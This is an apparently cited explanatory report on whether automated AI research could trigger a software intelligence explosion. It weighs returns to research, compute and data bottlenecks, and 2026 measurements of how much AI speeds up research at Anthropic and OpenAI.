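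Capability is harder to measure, because there is no public list of all the tasks in AI research and which of them AI can do. Tadepalli uses time horizons from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. A time horizon of four hours means that a model succeeds half the time on tasks that take a skilled human four hours. Since 2023, the horizon of the best models has doubled about every 131 days, and Tadepalli attributes 46% of that growth to software. From the lengths of METR's test tasks, he calculates that each doubling automates about 60% of the work that only humans could do before. From these figures, he gets returns of 3.45.

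In this model, AI never fully automates research, but progress can still accelerate if the human share of the work keeps shrinking fast enough. This is useful because many people doubt that the last few human tasks will ever disappear. But the calculation assumes that a task's difficulty depends only on its length. If choosing a good research direction takes an expert one hour and AI still does it badly, a longer time horizon is little help in predicting when AI will do it well.

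Both estimates are above 1, but their 95% intervals run from 0.45 to 2.52 for efficiency and from 0.60 to 8.22 for capability. Tadepalli drew 200,000 combinations of plausible inputs. In 49% of them, both returns exceeded 1. In another 37%, capability improved fast enough but efficiency did not. He warns that 49% is not the probability of an explosion. Almost any simulation would give a result near 50% when the central estimate is so close to the threshold and so uncertain.

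Efficiency is the weaker of the two in 80% of the combinations. Estimates of how fast efficiency is improving differ about tenfold. An explosion occurred in 85% of the fifth of combinations with the fastest improvement, but in none of the fifth with the slowest. Better measurements of how cheaply leading companies can run their models would therefore do more to settle the question than another record score on a test of ability.

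### Whether acceleration can last

Thorstad doubts the idea of an intelligence explosion. He takes the singularity hypothesis to mean that the intelligence of self-improving machines will grow at an accelerating rate until it exceeds the average human's by several orders of magnitude. Accelerating growth often stops. World population had been growing faster and faster when a well-known 1960 model showed it becoming infinite by 2026. In 2019 the United Nations expected it to level off at around 11 billion by 2100.

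He considers the hypothesis so extraordinary that it needs very strong evidence, and he gives four reasons why growth would slow: ideas get harder to find, a single bottleneck can hold up the whole process, physical limits constrain progress, and intelligence grows more slowly than the computing power behind it.

The standard model already includes the first of these as β. Thorstad argues that even a small decline in research productivity compounds into a very large one over many cycles of self-improvement. This is true, but the workforce compounds too. In Chan and colleagues' example, by the time progress is ten times faster, rising difficulty alone would have slowed it by a factor of about 390, while the extra labour alone would have sped it up by a factor of about 3,900. Thorstad says his point concerns what a fixed amount of research can achieve. Under full automation the amount is not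 fixed, so his examples from drugs and farming cannot settle whether r is above 1.

His argument about bottlenecks uses the same arithmetic as Amdahl's formula. In Tadepalli's model, this arithmetic holds at any given moment, but AI takes over the slow parts as it improves. A part that AI could never take over, or never speed up, would still stop the acceleration. Computing power for experiments may be such a part, and Tadepalli leaves it out of his model.

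Thorstad's claim about intelligence and computing power rests on a survey by Thompson and colleagues, which found that exponential growth in computing power had brought only linear gains in chess and Go ratings, weather forecasting and several other tasks. Ord shows why such comparisons are unreliable. Chess ratings are logarithmic, and every 400 points multiplies the odds of beating a given opponent by ten. A program that gains 400 points every decade therefore improves linearly in rating but exponentially in odds, and neither scale is the true measure of intelligence. This weakens Thorstad's argument, but it also supports his complaint that people who predict enormous growth in intelligence seldom say what they are measuring. Software efficiency is easier to define, which is one reason most models use it, but Ord points out that those models then describe an explosion of labour rather than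 of intelligence.

Thorstad is most persuasive about how long acceleration would last. The philosopher David Chalmers argued that greater intelligence always brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems, which roughly means that r never falls below 1. His evidence was that Alan Turing, whose design ability was only a little different from an average person's, had helped to create the computer, while the average person had not. Thorstad replies that this is a single case from the earliest days of computing, when the easiest discoveries had not yet been made. Ho and Whitfill's estimates are much better evidence, but they also describe one period, and nobody can be sure that r would stay the same while software became hundreds of times better.

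Chan and colleagues agree that r must eventually fall below 1, because no computer can do unlimited work. So Thorstad has a strong case against anyone who is confident that an explosion would continue through many orders of magnitude, but a weaker case against the possibility of an explosion that lasts a year or two. Even the shorter explosion might give one project a decisive strategic advantage, if Bostrom is right that a lead of months could be enough.

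### How large an explosion might be

The model in Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) includes a limit of this kind. The model starts when AI can replace each human researcher at a company with 30 equally able copies that think 30 times as fast. This multiplies research labour by 900, but Forethought expects software progress to become only about 8 times faster (range 2 to 32), because the computing power for experiments stays the same and the copies get in each other's way. The value of r probably starts between 0.4 and 3.6, with a median of 1.2, then falls with each doubling and reaches zero when software cannot get any better.

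These are the results, in years of AI progress at the recent pace:

| Amount of progress | Chance that it takes a year or less | Chance that it takes four months or less |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years | about 60% | about 40% |
| At least 10 years | about 20% | about 10% |

About three years passed between GPT-2, which could barely stay on topic, and ChatGPT. Forethought attributes half of recent progress to growing computing power, which its model holds constant. Fitting three years of overall progress into one year would therefore take six years' worth of software progress. Forethought thinks AI could not make thirty years of progress in one year without a completely new approach.

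The 60% is a separate estimate from the chance that r is above 1, which is also about 60%. A large initial jump can bring years of progress even if research then slows down. In an example from Eth and Davidson, the first doubling of software takes one month, but r is only 0.7, so each doubling takes 35% longer than the last. Software still becomes about 30 times better within a year. They compare this with the current yearly improvement in the best systems, including gains from extra hardware. So even someone who expects a fizzle has to allow for rapid progress in the first year after automation.

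The reliability of these percentages depends on how their inputs were estimated. Forethought's median of 1.2 for r starts with Epoch AI's estimate of 1.4 for image recognition. Forethought doubles it to allow for new capabilities and raises it again, to 4, for improvements made after training. It then cuts the figure to 3 because computing power for experiments would stop growing, to 1.7 because researchers would no longer have the easy discoveries that each new scale of hardware makes possible, and to 1.2 because software would be closer to its limits. Each step is defensible, but without the doubling the result would be about 0.6, and progress would slow from the start.

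The distance to the limits is even more uncertain. Forethought assumes that training the first such AI takes about 10,000 times as many calculations as a human brain performs while growing up and learning, so matching human efficiency would make training roughly 10,000 times more efficient. It then guesses that AI could learn 10,000 to 10 billion times more efficiently than a human, partly because people spend little of their lives studying any one subject and cannot copy what others have learnt. Allowing for uncertainty at both stages, it estimates that software could improve by a factor of a million to 10 quadrillion. Forethought says it does not put much faith in the specific numbers.

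A three-month lead would be much larger in effective compute if AI made ten years of progress in one year rather than three. Effective compute has recently grown about tenfold a year. At that baseline, the lead would give the leader about six times its rival's effective compute with three years of progress in one year, and about 300 times as much with ten.

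## Can computing power, data or waiting time stop the acceleration?

Twenty million artificial researchers would still have to test their ideas on the computers their company already owned. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that only about 10% of OpenAI's research and development computing power in 2024 went into final training runs, which produce the models it releases, and the rest went into experiments. A company that automated its research might have thousands of times as many ideas to test on the same computers. It would also need data to train each new model and time for the training to finish.

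### When only labour grows

Economists describe such situations with a production function that has a constant elasticity of substitution (CES). Kording and Marinescu's formula for physical and intelligence work is one example. For AI research, with equal weights on the two inputs, the function is

Y = (0.5 × K^ρ + 0.5 × L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

K is the computing power available for experiments, L is research labour and Y is the pace of software progress, all set to 1 at today's level. If ρ is negative, the two inputs are complements, and L^ρ shrinks towards zero as L grows. With K still at 1, the pace can therefore never exceed 0.5^(1/ρ), or 2^(−1/ρ). This ceiling is 32 times today's pace when ρ is −0.2 and 4 times when ρ is −0.5.

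Tom Davidson uses this formula in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) to state an objection that he then tries to answer. The table shows the pace of progress, as a multiple of today's pace, when labour grows but computing power does not.

| ρ | 100 times the labour | 10,000 times the labour | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 100 | no ceiling |
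| −0.1 | 7.7 | 36 | 1,024 |
| −0.2 | 6.0 | 15 | 32 |
| −0.4 | 3.9 | 5.3 | 5.7 |
| −0.5 | 3.3 | 3.9 | 4 |
| −1 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |

A company that went from 2,000 human researchers to 20 million artificial ones would be in the 10,000-fold column. If ρ were −0.5, it would make progress about four times as fast as before, and about four fifths of that gain would come from the first 200,000 researchers. Ideas would also keep getting harder to find, so once extra labour no longer raised the pace, progress would slow down even if r had looked well above 1.

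Computing power matters even when ρ is 0 and there is no ceiling. In that case, Ho and Whitfill, in *The Software Intelligence Explosion Debate Needs Experiments* (2025), multiply r by labour's share of research spending. They guess that a leading company spends about two thirds of the money on computing power, which leaves one third for labour. This lowers their central estimates of r from 1.2–1.9 to 0.4–0.6, and the acceleration fizzles out. Davidson lowered his estimate much less for the same reason, from 4 to 3. He reasoned that the most important experiments are nearly as big as the largest training runs. Because those runs grew along with computing power, researchers could never run many more of these experiments, so holding computing power fixed would slow them down less than it seems.

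A tight limit would also change who was likely to win a race. If every leading company had more AI labour than it could use, a company with twice the computing power would progress twice as fast. Nobody can acquire chips as quickly as software can improve. The world's stock of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year, so a company that kept the same share of that stock would add only about 35% to its chips in three months.

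### One set of data, two answers

Most estimates of ρ come from other parts of the economy. According to Davidson, they range from −1.2 to −0.15, and critics of the idea of a software-driven explosion have used −0.4, from a study of American manufacturing. The only direct attempt to measure it for AI research is by Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*

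Their method relies on how companies respond to prices. If wages double relative to the price of computing, a company that can easily replace people with computers will buy much more computing power per employee. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures this response. It is 0 if computing power per employee stays the same, 1 if it doubles and 2 if it quadruples. Since σ = 1/(1 − ρ), the inputs are complements when σ is below 1 and substitutes when it is above 1.

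Whitfill and Wu collected figures on staff numbers, wages, computing power and its price at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, giving 27 observations that each cover one company in one year. In the first version of their model, labour and raw computing power produce better algorithms. Computing became far cheaper relative to wages over the period, and the companies increased their use of it by a larger factor than its relative price fell. Whitfill and Wu therefore estimate σ at 2.58, which means the two inputs are strong substitutes and an explosion is possible.

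The second version replaces raw computing power with the number of experiments a company can run near the scale of its largest training runs. These runs grew so fast that each experiment became more expensive, even though each calculation became cheaper. The price of an experiment rose faster than wages, yet the companies did not switch to more people and fewer experiments. The resulting estimate of σ is −0.10. The model does not allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments. Whitfill and Wu show that an explosion is then possible only if ideas get easier to find as software improves. They consider this fairly implausible, because human researchers alone could then have set off an explosion.

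Both answers hold up fairly well when the sample changes. When the sample includes only DeepMind, which has the best wage data, σ is 2.30 in the first version and −0.01 in the second. Pricing computing power differently lowers the first estimate to 0.89. Whitfill and Wu call this qualitatively similar, but it is below 1, the line between substitutes and complements. The practical difference is small, because with equal weights the ceiling would still be over 300 times today's pace.

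The worst data are on how much computing power companies used for research. Whitfill and Wu relied on a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research computing as on training in 2024, and they applied that ratio to every company in every year. The number of near-frontier experiments in their data therefore never changes, even though the second version is meant to measure the effect of that number. The ratio also looks very different from the estimate that 90% of OpenAI's computing power went into experiments, perhaps because much of what the company counted as training never led to a released model. σ is unaffected if the ratio is wrong by the same factor for every company and year, but both estimates could be wrong if the true ratio changed over the decade.

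Whitfill and Wu do not choose between the two versions in their paper, although they have said they would pick the second if they had to. The first relies on better data. But if it were correct, taking the size of training runs into account should not have changed the estimate, and it moved the estimate from 2.58 to −0.10. This is only modest evidence for the second version, because there is so little data.

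### Whether experiments must grow with the frontier

The two versions differ over what happens to experiments as software improves. Suppose a company divides its computers equally between training its next model and running experiments, and a useful experiment takes 1% as much computing power as the training run. The company can then run 100 experiments. If its software becomes twice as efficient and researchers can still learn what they need from test models like the old ones, each experiment takes half as much computing power and the company can run 200. After ten doublings it can run more than 100,000. The number of experiments then grows along with the number of artificial researchers, and a negative ρ no longer imposes a ceiling, because neither input is fixed.

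If a useful experiment must always be 1% of the size of the latest training run, the company can still run only 100. Better software lets each experiment use less compute, but it also increases the next model's effective compute by the same proportion, so the two effects cancel out. Chan and colleagues conclude from the limited data that a software-driven explosion would not be possible in this case, and that nobody yet knows whether experiments really have to scale this way.

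Some people who build large models think small tests are often misleading. Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, has described many innovations that "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale". Training a model to reason at length before it answers would probably have been a waste of time with GPT-2, but it became very important for much larger models. Josephson reports in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* that the improvements that help most at large scale are roughly the ones that take the most computing power to find and confirm.

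On the other hand, researchers can already predict some properties of large models from very small ones, and better research might extend these predictions. A company could also stop making its models more capable for a while and use each gain in efficiency to train equally capable ones with less computing power. It could then run more experiments and more copies of its AI researchers, but the researchers would be no smarter, and Tadepalli doubts that having more of them would make up for that.

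### Reasons to doubt a tight limit

Davidson accepts that a shortage of computing power could stop an explosion, but thinks it probably would not until a late stage. One of his arguments is that estimates from factories cover too narrow a range. In most of them, the ratio of labour to capital varies only about twofold, whereas automation could multiply research labour by thousands. The CES formula was not designed for changes that large, and nobody has tested it on them.

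The formula gives some support to his doubts. It treats the two inputs alike, so a fixed number of researchers would also cap what extra computing power could achieve. The computing power used to train leading models has grown four- or fivefold a year since 2010, much faster than the companies' staffs. If ρ were −0.4 for raw computing power, adding more should be nearly useless by now, and companies would have little reason to keep buying it. This argument does not apply to near-frontier experiments, whose number has not grown in the same way.

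Estimates from factories also measure the effect of more workers, not smarter or faster ones. Davidson cites a survey that asked eight AI researchers how much faster progress would be if everyone at their company were as good as its best employee.

 

The median of the eight guesses was that an ordinary company would move six times as fast if all its staff were as good as its best employee. But with ρ at −0.4, even unlimited superintelligent labour would make it at most 5.7 times as fast. At least one of the two figures must be wrong, although eight guesses are weak evidence about which.

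Davidson thinks such low ceilings are implausible. With abundant labour, a company could design every test more carefully, run smaller tests, stop failing ones early and optimise all of its code. A washing-machine factory has few comparable opportunities. He considers a ceiling below 10 implausible and one below 30 somewhat implausible, which puts ρ between −0.2 and 0. He bases this judgement partly on conversations with AI researchers, and concedes that a sceptic could accept a low ceiling.

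He also points out that labour and capital replace each other more easily over long periods, perhaps because firms invent new methods that suit whatever they have plenty of. Fast-thinking AIs might reorganise research in days or weeks instead of decades. But they would also need experiments to find out which new methods worked.

He replies that if near-frontier experiments were essential, software progress should have slowed over the past decade, and it did not. The largest training runs grew faster than the world's supply of computing power in that period, so the world could run fewer experiments near that scale. This is a good point about the world as a whole, but it is weaker for a single company. A company that raised its spending on training runs and on experiments from $1 million each to $100 million each could run as many near-frontier experiments as before.

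After allowing for limited computing power, Davidson estimates a 10% to 40% chance that software alone will raise effective training compute at least 100,000-fold within a year. In a 2026 essay for Epoch AI, Anson Ho, who expects the limits to be strong, puts the chance of an increase that large at about 15%. Ho's estimate falls within Davidson's range, although they emphasise opposite sides of the argument.

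### Gains that appear only at scale

Ho's essay discusses another way in which progress might depend on computing power, which is that better algorithms might save proportionally more of it in larger training runs. Researchers usually assume that the proportion saved is the same at any size. Gundlach and colleagues tested this assumption in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) by comparing a modern Transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the older LSTM design. The Transformer was 6.3 times as efficient in a run of 10¹⁵ calculations and 26 times as efficient in a run 30 times as large. Extending the trend to 10²³ calculations gives a total gain of over 20,000 times.

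Most of that gain came from switching to the Transformer and from finding a better balance between model size and the amount of training data. Other inventions contributed little. Software can therefore seem to improve quickly just because companies train bigger models, which get more out of the same few inventions.

This would make estimates of r too high. In the earlier example, efficiency doubled six times while research labour doubled four times, so r was 1.5. Suppose three of the six doublings happened only because larger training runs made old inventions more valuable. Research would then have produced the other three, and r would be 0.75. The lower figure would apply to a company with a fixed stock of computers. Scale-dependent gains could also explain why progress did not slow when near-frontier experiments became scarcer, which weakens Davidson's reply.

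However, Gundlach and colleagues ran no experiments above 10¹⁸ calculations, so they had to extend the trend by a factor of 100,000. They also left out improvements made after the main training run. Ho thinks software becomes closer to ten times as efficient each year, with an 80% range of 2 to 50, rather than three times as many estimates of r assume. Going from three to ten would roughly double r. He now considers an explosion less likely than he did before, but does not rule it out. Automated researchers might find inventions that help a great deal without larger training runs, though he wonders why humans have not already found them if they are easy to find.

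### Running out of human text

Ho doubts that scale explains all of the progress in AI, because models kept improving in the year before his essay even though training runs grew little. He thinks better data is a more plausible explanation. Companies now filter what they take from the web, add text written by other models and pay for specialised material. OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions of dollars on data, including practice environments where models learn by trial and error.

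Chan and colleagues cite a projection that the supply of internet text will grow too slowly after 2028 to support even the present rate of progress. Faster progress would presumably use up the supply sooner. People can also write demonstrations for a model to imitate, but they may struggle to do so for a model that is better than they are.

One partial answer to limited data is for algorithms to learn more from the same text, and some researchers believe that most past improvements did this. Another is synthetic data, which models produce themselves. A small model can learn a lot from a larger one's output. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of its teacher's abilities with 3% of the computing power used to train the teacher. But this helps smaller models catch up and does not by itself improve the best model. It also makes software progress look faster than it is, since researchers normally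 don't count the computing power used to train the teacher.

To go further, a model needs feedback from something other than a better model. In mathematics and programming, it can attempt a problem many times, have a program check the answers, and learn from the attempts that succeed. AI research suits this method unusually well, because an agent can change training code, run it and measure whether the new version learns faster. A shortage of human text is therefore less likely to stop AI from improving at AI research than at subjects such as biology, where feedback is slower and more expensive. But these checks use computing power, so the method partly replaces a shortage of data with a greater need for computers.

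### Waiting for a model to train

Training a leading model can take three months or more. A company that had to finish one training run before starting the next could complete at most four a year, however many researchers it had. Ord's work on generation time shows that this limit would prevent infinite growth but still allow very fast growth if each model were a big enough improvement on the last.

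More efficient software could shorten the wait for training runs, as Eth and Davidson argue in their report for Forethought. If training became four times as efficient, a three-month run would take about three weeks, but the new model would be no more capable than one the company could have trained before. If the company used the whole gain to train a more capable model, the run would take three months again. It could also divide the gain, training a somewhat more capable model in somewhat less time.

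The company could also keep improving a model it had already trained. By one set of estimates, a single such improvement usually raised performance as much as training with 5 to 30 times more compute would. Chan and colleagues think these methods might avoid much of the waiting, but say nobody knows how much they can improve a model.

Some research would take time even without long training runs, because one experiment often depends on the result of another. The standard model leaves this out. Ho and Whitfill note that the model predicts almost instant, unlimited progress if there are enough researchers, whereas even infinitely many copies of the AI researcher Alec Radford could not achieve that in five minutes. The economist Phil Trammell has proposed a version in which the current quality of software limits how much progress can be gained by adding researchers at any one time. This version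 is more realistic, but its parameters are even harder to estimate.

### Experiments that could settle the question

The most direct test would be for an AI company to give its research teams random amounts of labour and computing power and compare their progress. This would be expensive, so Cunningham and colleagues suggest cheaper versions. A company could vary the amount of AI labour instead of moving people. An even cheaper option would be to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both.

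The survey would show whether labour or computing power was scarcer today, but it would reveal little about how far adding labour could speed up progress. In the formula with equal weights, doubling labour alone speeds up progress by 37% if ρ is −0.5 and by 41% if ρ is 0. No manager could reliably tell those apart, although adding labour can speed up progress at most fourfold at the first value and without limit at the second. With 100 times the labour, progress would be 3.3 times as fast if ρ is −0.5 and 10 times as fast if ρ is 0, a difference that a trial might well detect. A company could run such a trial by giving a team 100 times as many AI agents, though not 100 times as many people, while keeping its computing budget for experiments fixed.

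A second kind of experiment would test many proposed improvements in small, medium and very large training runs. If the improvements that worked best in small runs usually worked best in large ones too, companies could do most of their research with little computing power, and Whitfill and Wu's first version would be closer to the truth. Only a few companies have enough computing power for the largest runs.

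Ho and Whitfill also want experiments that separate the effects of better data and better algorithms, for instance by training old designs on new data. They suggested in 2025 that a large role for data would make an explosion less likely. In his later essay, Ho suggested that AI might drive an explosion just by building better practice environments. Interpreting the results would therefore also require evidence on how much of the new data AI can produce without people.

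Until companies run such trials, their budgets are the next best evidence. There are no public figures on how much computing power they use to run AI researchers and how much they use to test ideas. Chan and colleagues want governments to consider making companies report how they divide their research spending between people, experiments and AI labour. If a company kept buying chips for experiments while it had AI researchers to spare, that would show that it found computing power scarcer than research labour.

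## What measurements and forecasts of AI-driven AI research show

AI companies now publish some figures about their own research, but not the most useful ones. In July 2026 OpenAI said that the share of its research computing power spent on running coding AIs had grown a hundredfold in six months. Cunningham and colleagues cite this growth but do not know the actual share. A rise from 0.01% to 1% would hardly matter, while a rise from 0.5% to 50% would make AI labour one of the company's largest research costs.

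Most published figures describe how much of the research work AI does. Fewer describe how much faster AI systems improve as a result, and the improvement can be small even when AI does much of the work. For example, if a company's researchers spent most of their time waiting for experiments to finish, AI could write all of the company's code and barely speed up its research.

### How much of the work AI does

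According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), the company's AI model, Claude, wrote more than 80% of the code added to its software by May 2026, up from a few per cent before February 2025. The typical engineer was adding eight times as many lines of code a day as in 2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, and METR (2026) finds it hard to say how much research a given amount of code is worth. Some of the extra code does jobs that nobody would otherwise have done. In April 2026, for example, Claude made over 800 fixes that cut one kind of error a thousandfold. The engineer in charge thought the work would have taken a person four years, and the company would probably never have assigned anyone to it for that long.

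Employees' own estimates are also hard to interpret. In March 2026, Anthropic asked 130 members of its research teams how much they produced with Mythos Preview, then its strongest model, compared with having no AI. The median answer was four times as much, though Anthropic expects the true figure was somewhat lower. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* explains that, taken literally, this answer means Anthropic would be equally well off if it lost all its AI but its technical staff did everything, including meetings, four times as fast. Redwood Research considers this equivalence very unlikely.

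People can also misjudge their own speed. In an early 2025 trial, METR randomly chose when experienced programmers could use AI. The AI slowed them down, although they believed it had helped. Newer models seem to speed programmers up, but METR no longer trusts this kind of trial. Some programmers refused to take part or held back tasks because they expected to work more slowly without AI. Many also now run several AI agents at once, which makes it hard to measure how long each task takes.

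In September 2026, Anthropic tried to measure directly how much of its research work AI does. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes the scale, which runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works entirely alone. At AL3, AI does large portions of a task under close direction. At AL4, it does most of a task after one high-level instruction, while a person supervises. Chan and colleagues report that the share of work at AL4 rose from 1% in March to 26% in August. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* presents the resulting index as a way for outsiders to follow AI's role. The company based the index on Slack messages and other internal records. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* notes that Anthropic admits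 one weakness, the risk of using AI to judge AI's work.

The 26% figure, even if accurate, is the share of tasks led by AI, not the increase in research speed. If those tasks used to take up 26% of everyone's time, now took none, and nothing else changed, research would go about 1.35 times as fast. The gain would be smaller if AI mostly led tasks that had always been quick, and larger if it also sped up much of the remaining 74%.

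OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measures how much labour AI agents do in the company's research organisation. By mid-August, the agents worked 3.1 eight-hour days for every day that a person worked. Before June, they had worked less in total than the people. The median researcher used over $600 worth of AI a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and the heaviest-using tenth used more than $7,000. Experiments per researcher were at their highest since January 2025, although OpenAI's computing power had also grown a lot. Very little of the agents' output was high-level planning.

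According to OpenAI's account, the company restricted work on its Astra model in August for security reasons, and the computing power used for Astra-class training runs fell by 59% within a week. Runs on other models took up about 85% of the freed computing power. Researchers evidently had other experiments ready, as one would expect if computing power limited research more than ideas did.

OpenAI says it has reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. But people had to step in at least once during more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours. Naam takes these data as a warning about benchmarks. The agents succeeded without help on 86% of tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes, and Naam estimates that they had an 80% success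 rate at a task length of about 15 minutes. In METR's tests, Mythos Preview had an 80% success rate at a task length of three hours.

If an AI needs help with 14% of its quarter-hour steps, it would complete fewer than one in a hundred eight-hour days (32 steps) unaided. This estimate is too pessimistic, because an AI can notice and correct its own mistakes, and researchers sometimes step in only because they have changed their minds. Still, it shows why an AI can do most of the labour in a laboratory and be far from able to run one.

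### How strong the feedback has to be

Cunningham and colleagues ask how much a small gain in AI capability speeds up the research that produces the next gain. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many tests into one number. Claude Opus 4.8, for instance, scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7. Their condition for self-sustaining acceleration, in which progress keeps speeding up without more people or computing power, is

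returns to research × research gain per point × points per unit of software progress > 1

They set the returns to research at 1 because the efficiency of algorithms and the inputs to research have both roughly tripled each year. The last term is about 6.5, because a tenfold increase in effective compute adds about 15 points, and 15 divided by the natural logarithm of 10 is 6.5. The middle term must therefore be more than 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 0.15, which means each extra point has to make research about 15% more productive.

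To estimate the actual gain, Cunningham and colleagues compare Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which scores 16 points lower. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, no study had clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. If Anthropic's staff became four times as productive over those 16 points, each point added about 9%, because 1.09¹⁶ is about 4. A gain of 15% per point would have made them more than nine times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the loop is not yet strong enough to sustain itself, but they expect each point to be worth more as models improve. Chan and colleagues, who rely on this calculation, think the newest systems are probably approaching the threshold.

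Naam thinks the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger, whereas the 15% it needs is less than twice 9%. Much of the difference could come from how one treats the fourfold figure. Cunningham and colleagues think it is very likely too high, and use it to show that the loop falls short even with a generous figure. They also point out that labour is only one input to research. If labour makes up a third of research effort, as Ho and Whitfill guess it does of spending, then making staff four times as productive multiplies the total by the cube root of four, or about 1.6. That is a gain of 3% per point, a fifth of the 15% needed. If staff were really only twice as productive, the gain would be about 1.5% per point, or a tenth.

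These corrections reproduce Naam's range, so the two estimates may describe much the same loop under looser and stricter assumptions. The stricter estimate is the better guide to the period before mid-2026, because staff seem to overrate their gains and experiments need computers. Naam also means a more demanding kind of self-improvement, in which AI works without the help that OpenAI's agents still need.

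The 15% threshold is at least as uncertain as the 9% figure. If software becomes ten times as efficient each year, as Ho believes, the returns to research roughly double and the threshold falls to about 7%. A gain of 9% per point would then exceed it, though a gain of 3% would not. But the threshold is higher than 15% if the recent surge in AI labour has made research inputs grow faster than Cunningham and colleagues assume.

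### Faster progress inside the companies

If AI is speeding up research, models should be improving faster. Anthropic's April 2026 technical report on Mythos Preview showed this acceleration, but the company credited it to human research, according to *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a set of notes on the report. In August, Anthropic said that AI made its research significantly faster, but probably not yet twice as fast (Benzinga, 2026). METR later judged that this public report "overall understates" the research speedup, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

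METR studied Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff from mid-August to late October. It concluded on 5 November that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. The main measurement behind this was growth on Anthropic's own version of the capabilities index, which had been 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), as quoted in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

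METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It attributes about 80% of the acceleration to AI, though it considers this number very uncertain, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). On the simplest reading, if the old pace was 1 and the new one is 1.9, AI accounts for 80% of the extra 0.9, or 0.72. Without AI, the pace would have been about 1.18, so AI makes progress about 1.6 times as fast.

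That matches the cube root of four. The match may be luck, but it shows how researchers could really be four times as productive while their company progresses less than twice as fast. By October, staff using Anthropic's strongest internal model put their productivity gain at about twelvefold, double what they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. METR treats these informal Slack polls as very weak evidence. Even if the polls are taken literally, a doubling would pass the 15% threshold only if the newer model scored less than about five points higher.

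The pace of research could also double without starting a self-sustaining acceleration. If AI's help made research 1.6 times as fast and then stopped improving, progress would settle at the higher pace. Outside inputs are also still growing. Anthropic's spending on computing is growing about fourfold a year, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. METR saw no shortage of ideas, computing power or data that would stop further progress over the next twelve months, but it changed its mind about possible obstacles several times during the study and has little confidence in this conclusion.

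Outsiders can't check much of METR's reasoning because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most useful, which makes the estimate harder to rely on. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said that publishing exactly what was driving the speed-up could give others a road map for going faster. So a leading company is trying to keep the sources of its acceleration from its rivals, as people who expect a single winner would predict.

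There are other possible explanations for the faster progress. METR points out that the index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate how much the models have improved at other tasks. Anthropic's earlier pace may also have been unusually slow. And AI progress has sped up before without much help from AI. Epoch AI found that the best score on its index began to grow about 90% faster in April 2024, around the time companies turned to reinforcement learning and to models that reason before they answer. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI notes that companies were also letting models use more computing power on each question in those months, which makes the causes hard to separate. One of Epoch AI's four measures showed no acceleration. That measure used programming tasks on which models get five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that companies had not been training for.

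Human researchers nearly doubled the pace in 2024 by finding a better way to train models, so they could have done something similar in late 2025. More computing power for running AI agents might also have helped, and METR's finding on training compute does not rule this out. Epoch AI estimates that this capacity grew 4.6-fold in a year, while total computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. A company with more of it can run more agents even if each agent is no better than before, but the resulting acceleration lasts only as long as the capacity keeps growing.

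METR's case for a lasting acceleration also depends on unreleased models. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, explains that someone looking only at released models could see one jump when Mythos appeared and otherwise no change in the trend. Anthropic finished training three further models between July and October. Anthropic estimated a 1.7-fold acceleration in its report on Haiku 5.5, and the estimate rose to 1.9-fold when METR included the unreleased models.

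AI may be speeding up research at OpenAI as well as at Anthropic. OpenAI says its figures fit the impression of many of its staff that AI agents are meaningfully accelerating their research. But it does not expect overall progress to increase as fast as the use of agents, and it gives no figure for the overall speed-up.

### AI against human researchers

Controlled tests can measure what AI contributes by itself, which is hard to tell from company records because people choose the problems and correct the mistakes. Anthropic gives each new Claude model the same code for training a small AI and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible. It also had a group of Claude agents work on how a weaker model could supervise a stronger one, an open problem in AI safety.

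Other tests cover different parts of the research process. Chan and colleagues describe both an automated system that wrote a research paper and OpenAI's tests of GPT-6 on debugging problems. Cunningham and colleagues use the companies' own technical reports to summarise how recent models did on optimisation problems.

| Test | What the AI did | Human comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, code speed | Rewrote training code to run faster | A skilled researcher needs 4 to 8 hours to make it 4 times as fast | About 3 times as fast in May 2025, 52 times in April 2026 |
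| Anthropic, AI safety problem | Proposed and ran its own experiments, for 800 hours in total and about $18,000 | Two researchers closed 23% of the performance gap in about a week | Closed 97% of the gap |
| Chan and colleagues, research paper | Generated ideas, ran experiments and wrote a paper | Peer reviewers for a workshop at a leading machine-learning conference judged the paper | The paper passed |
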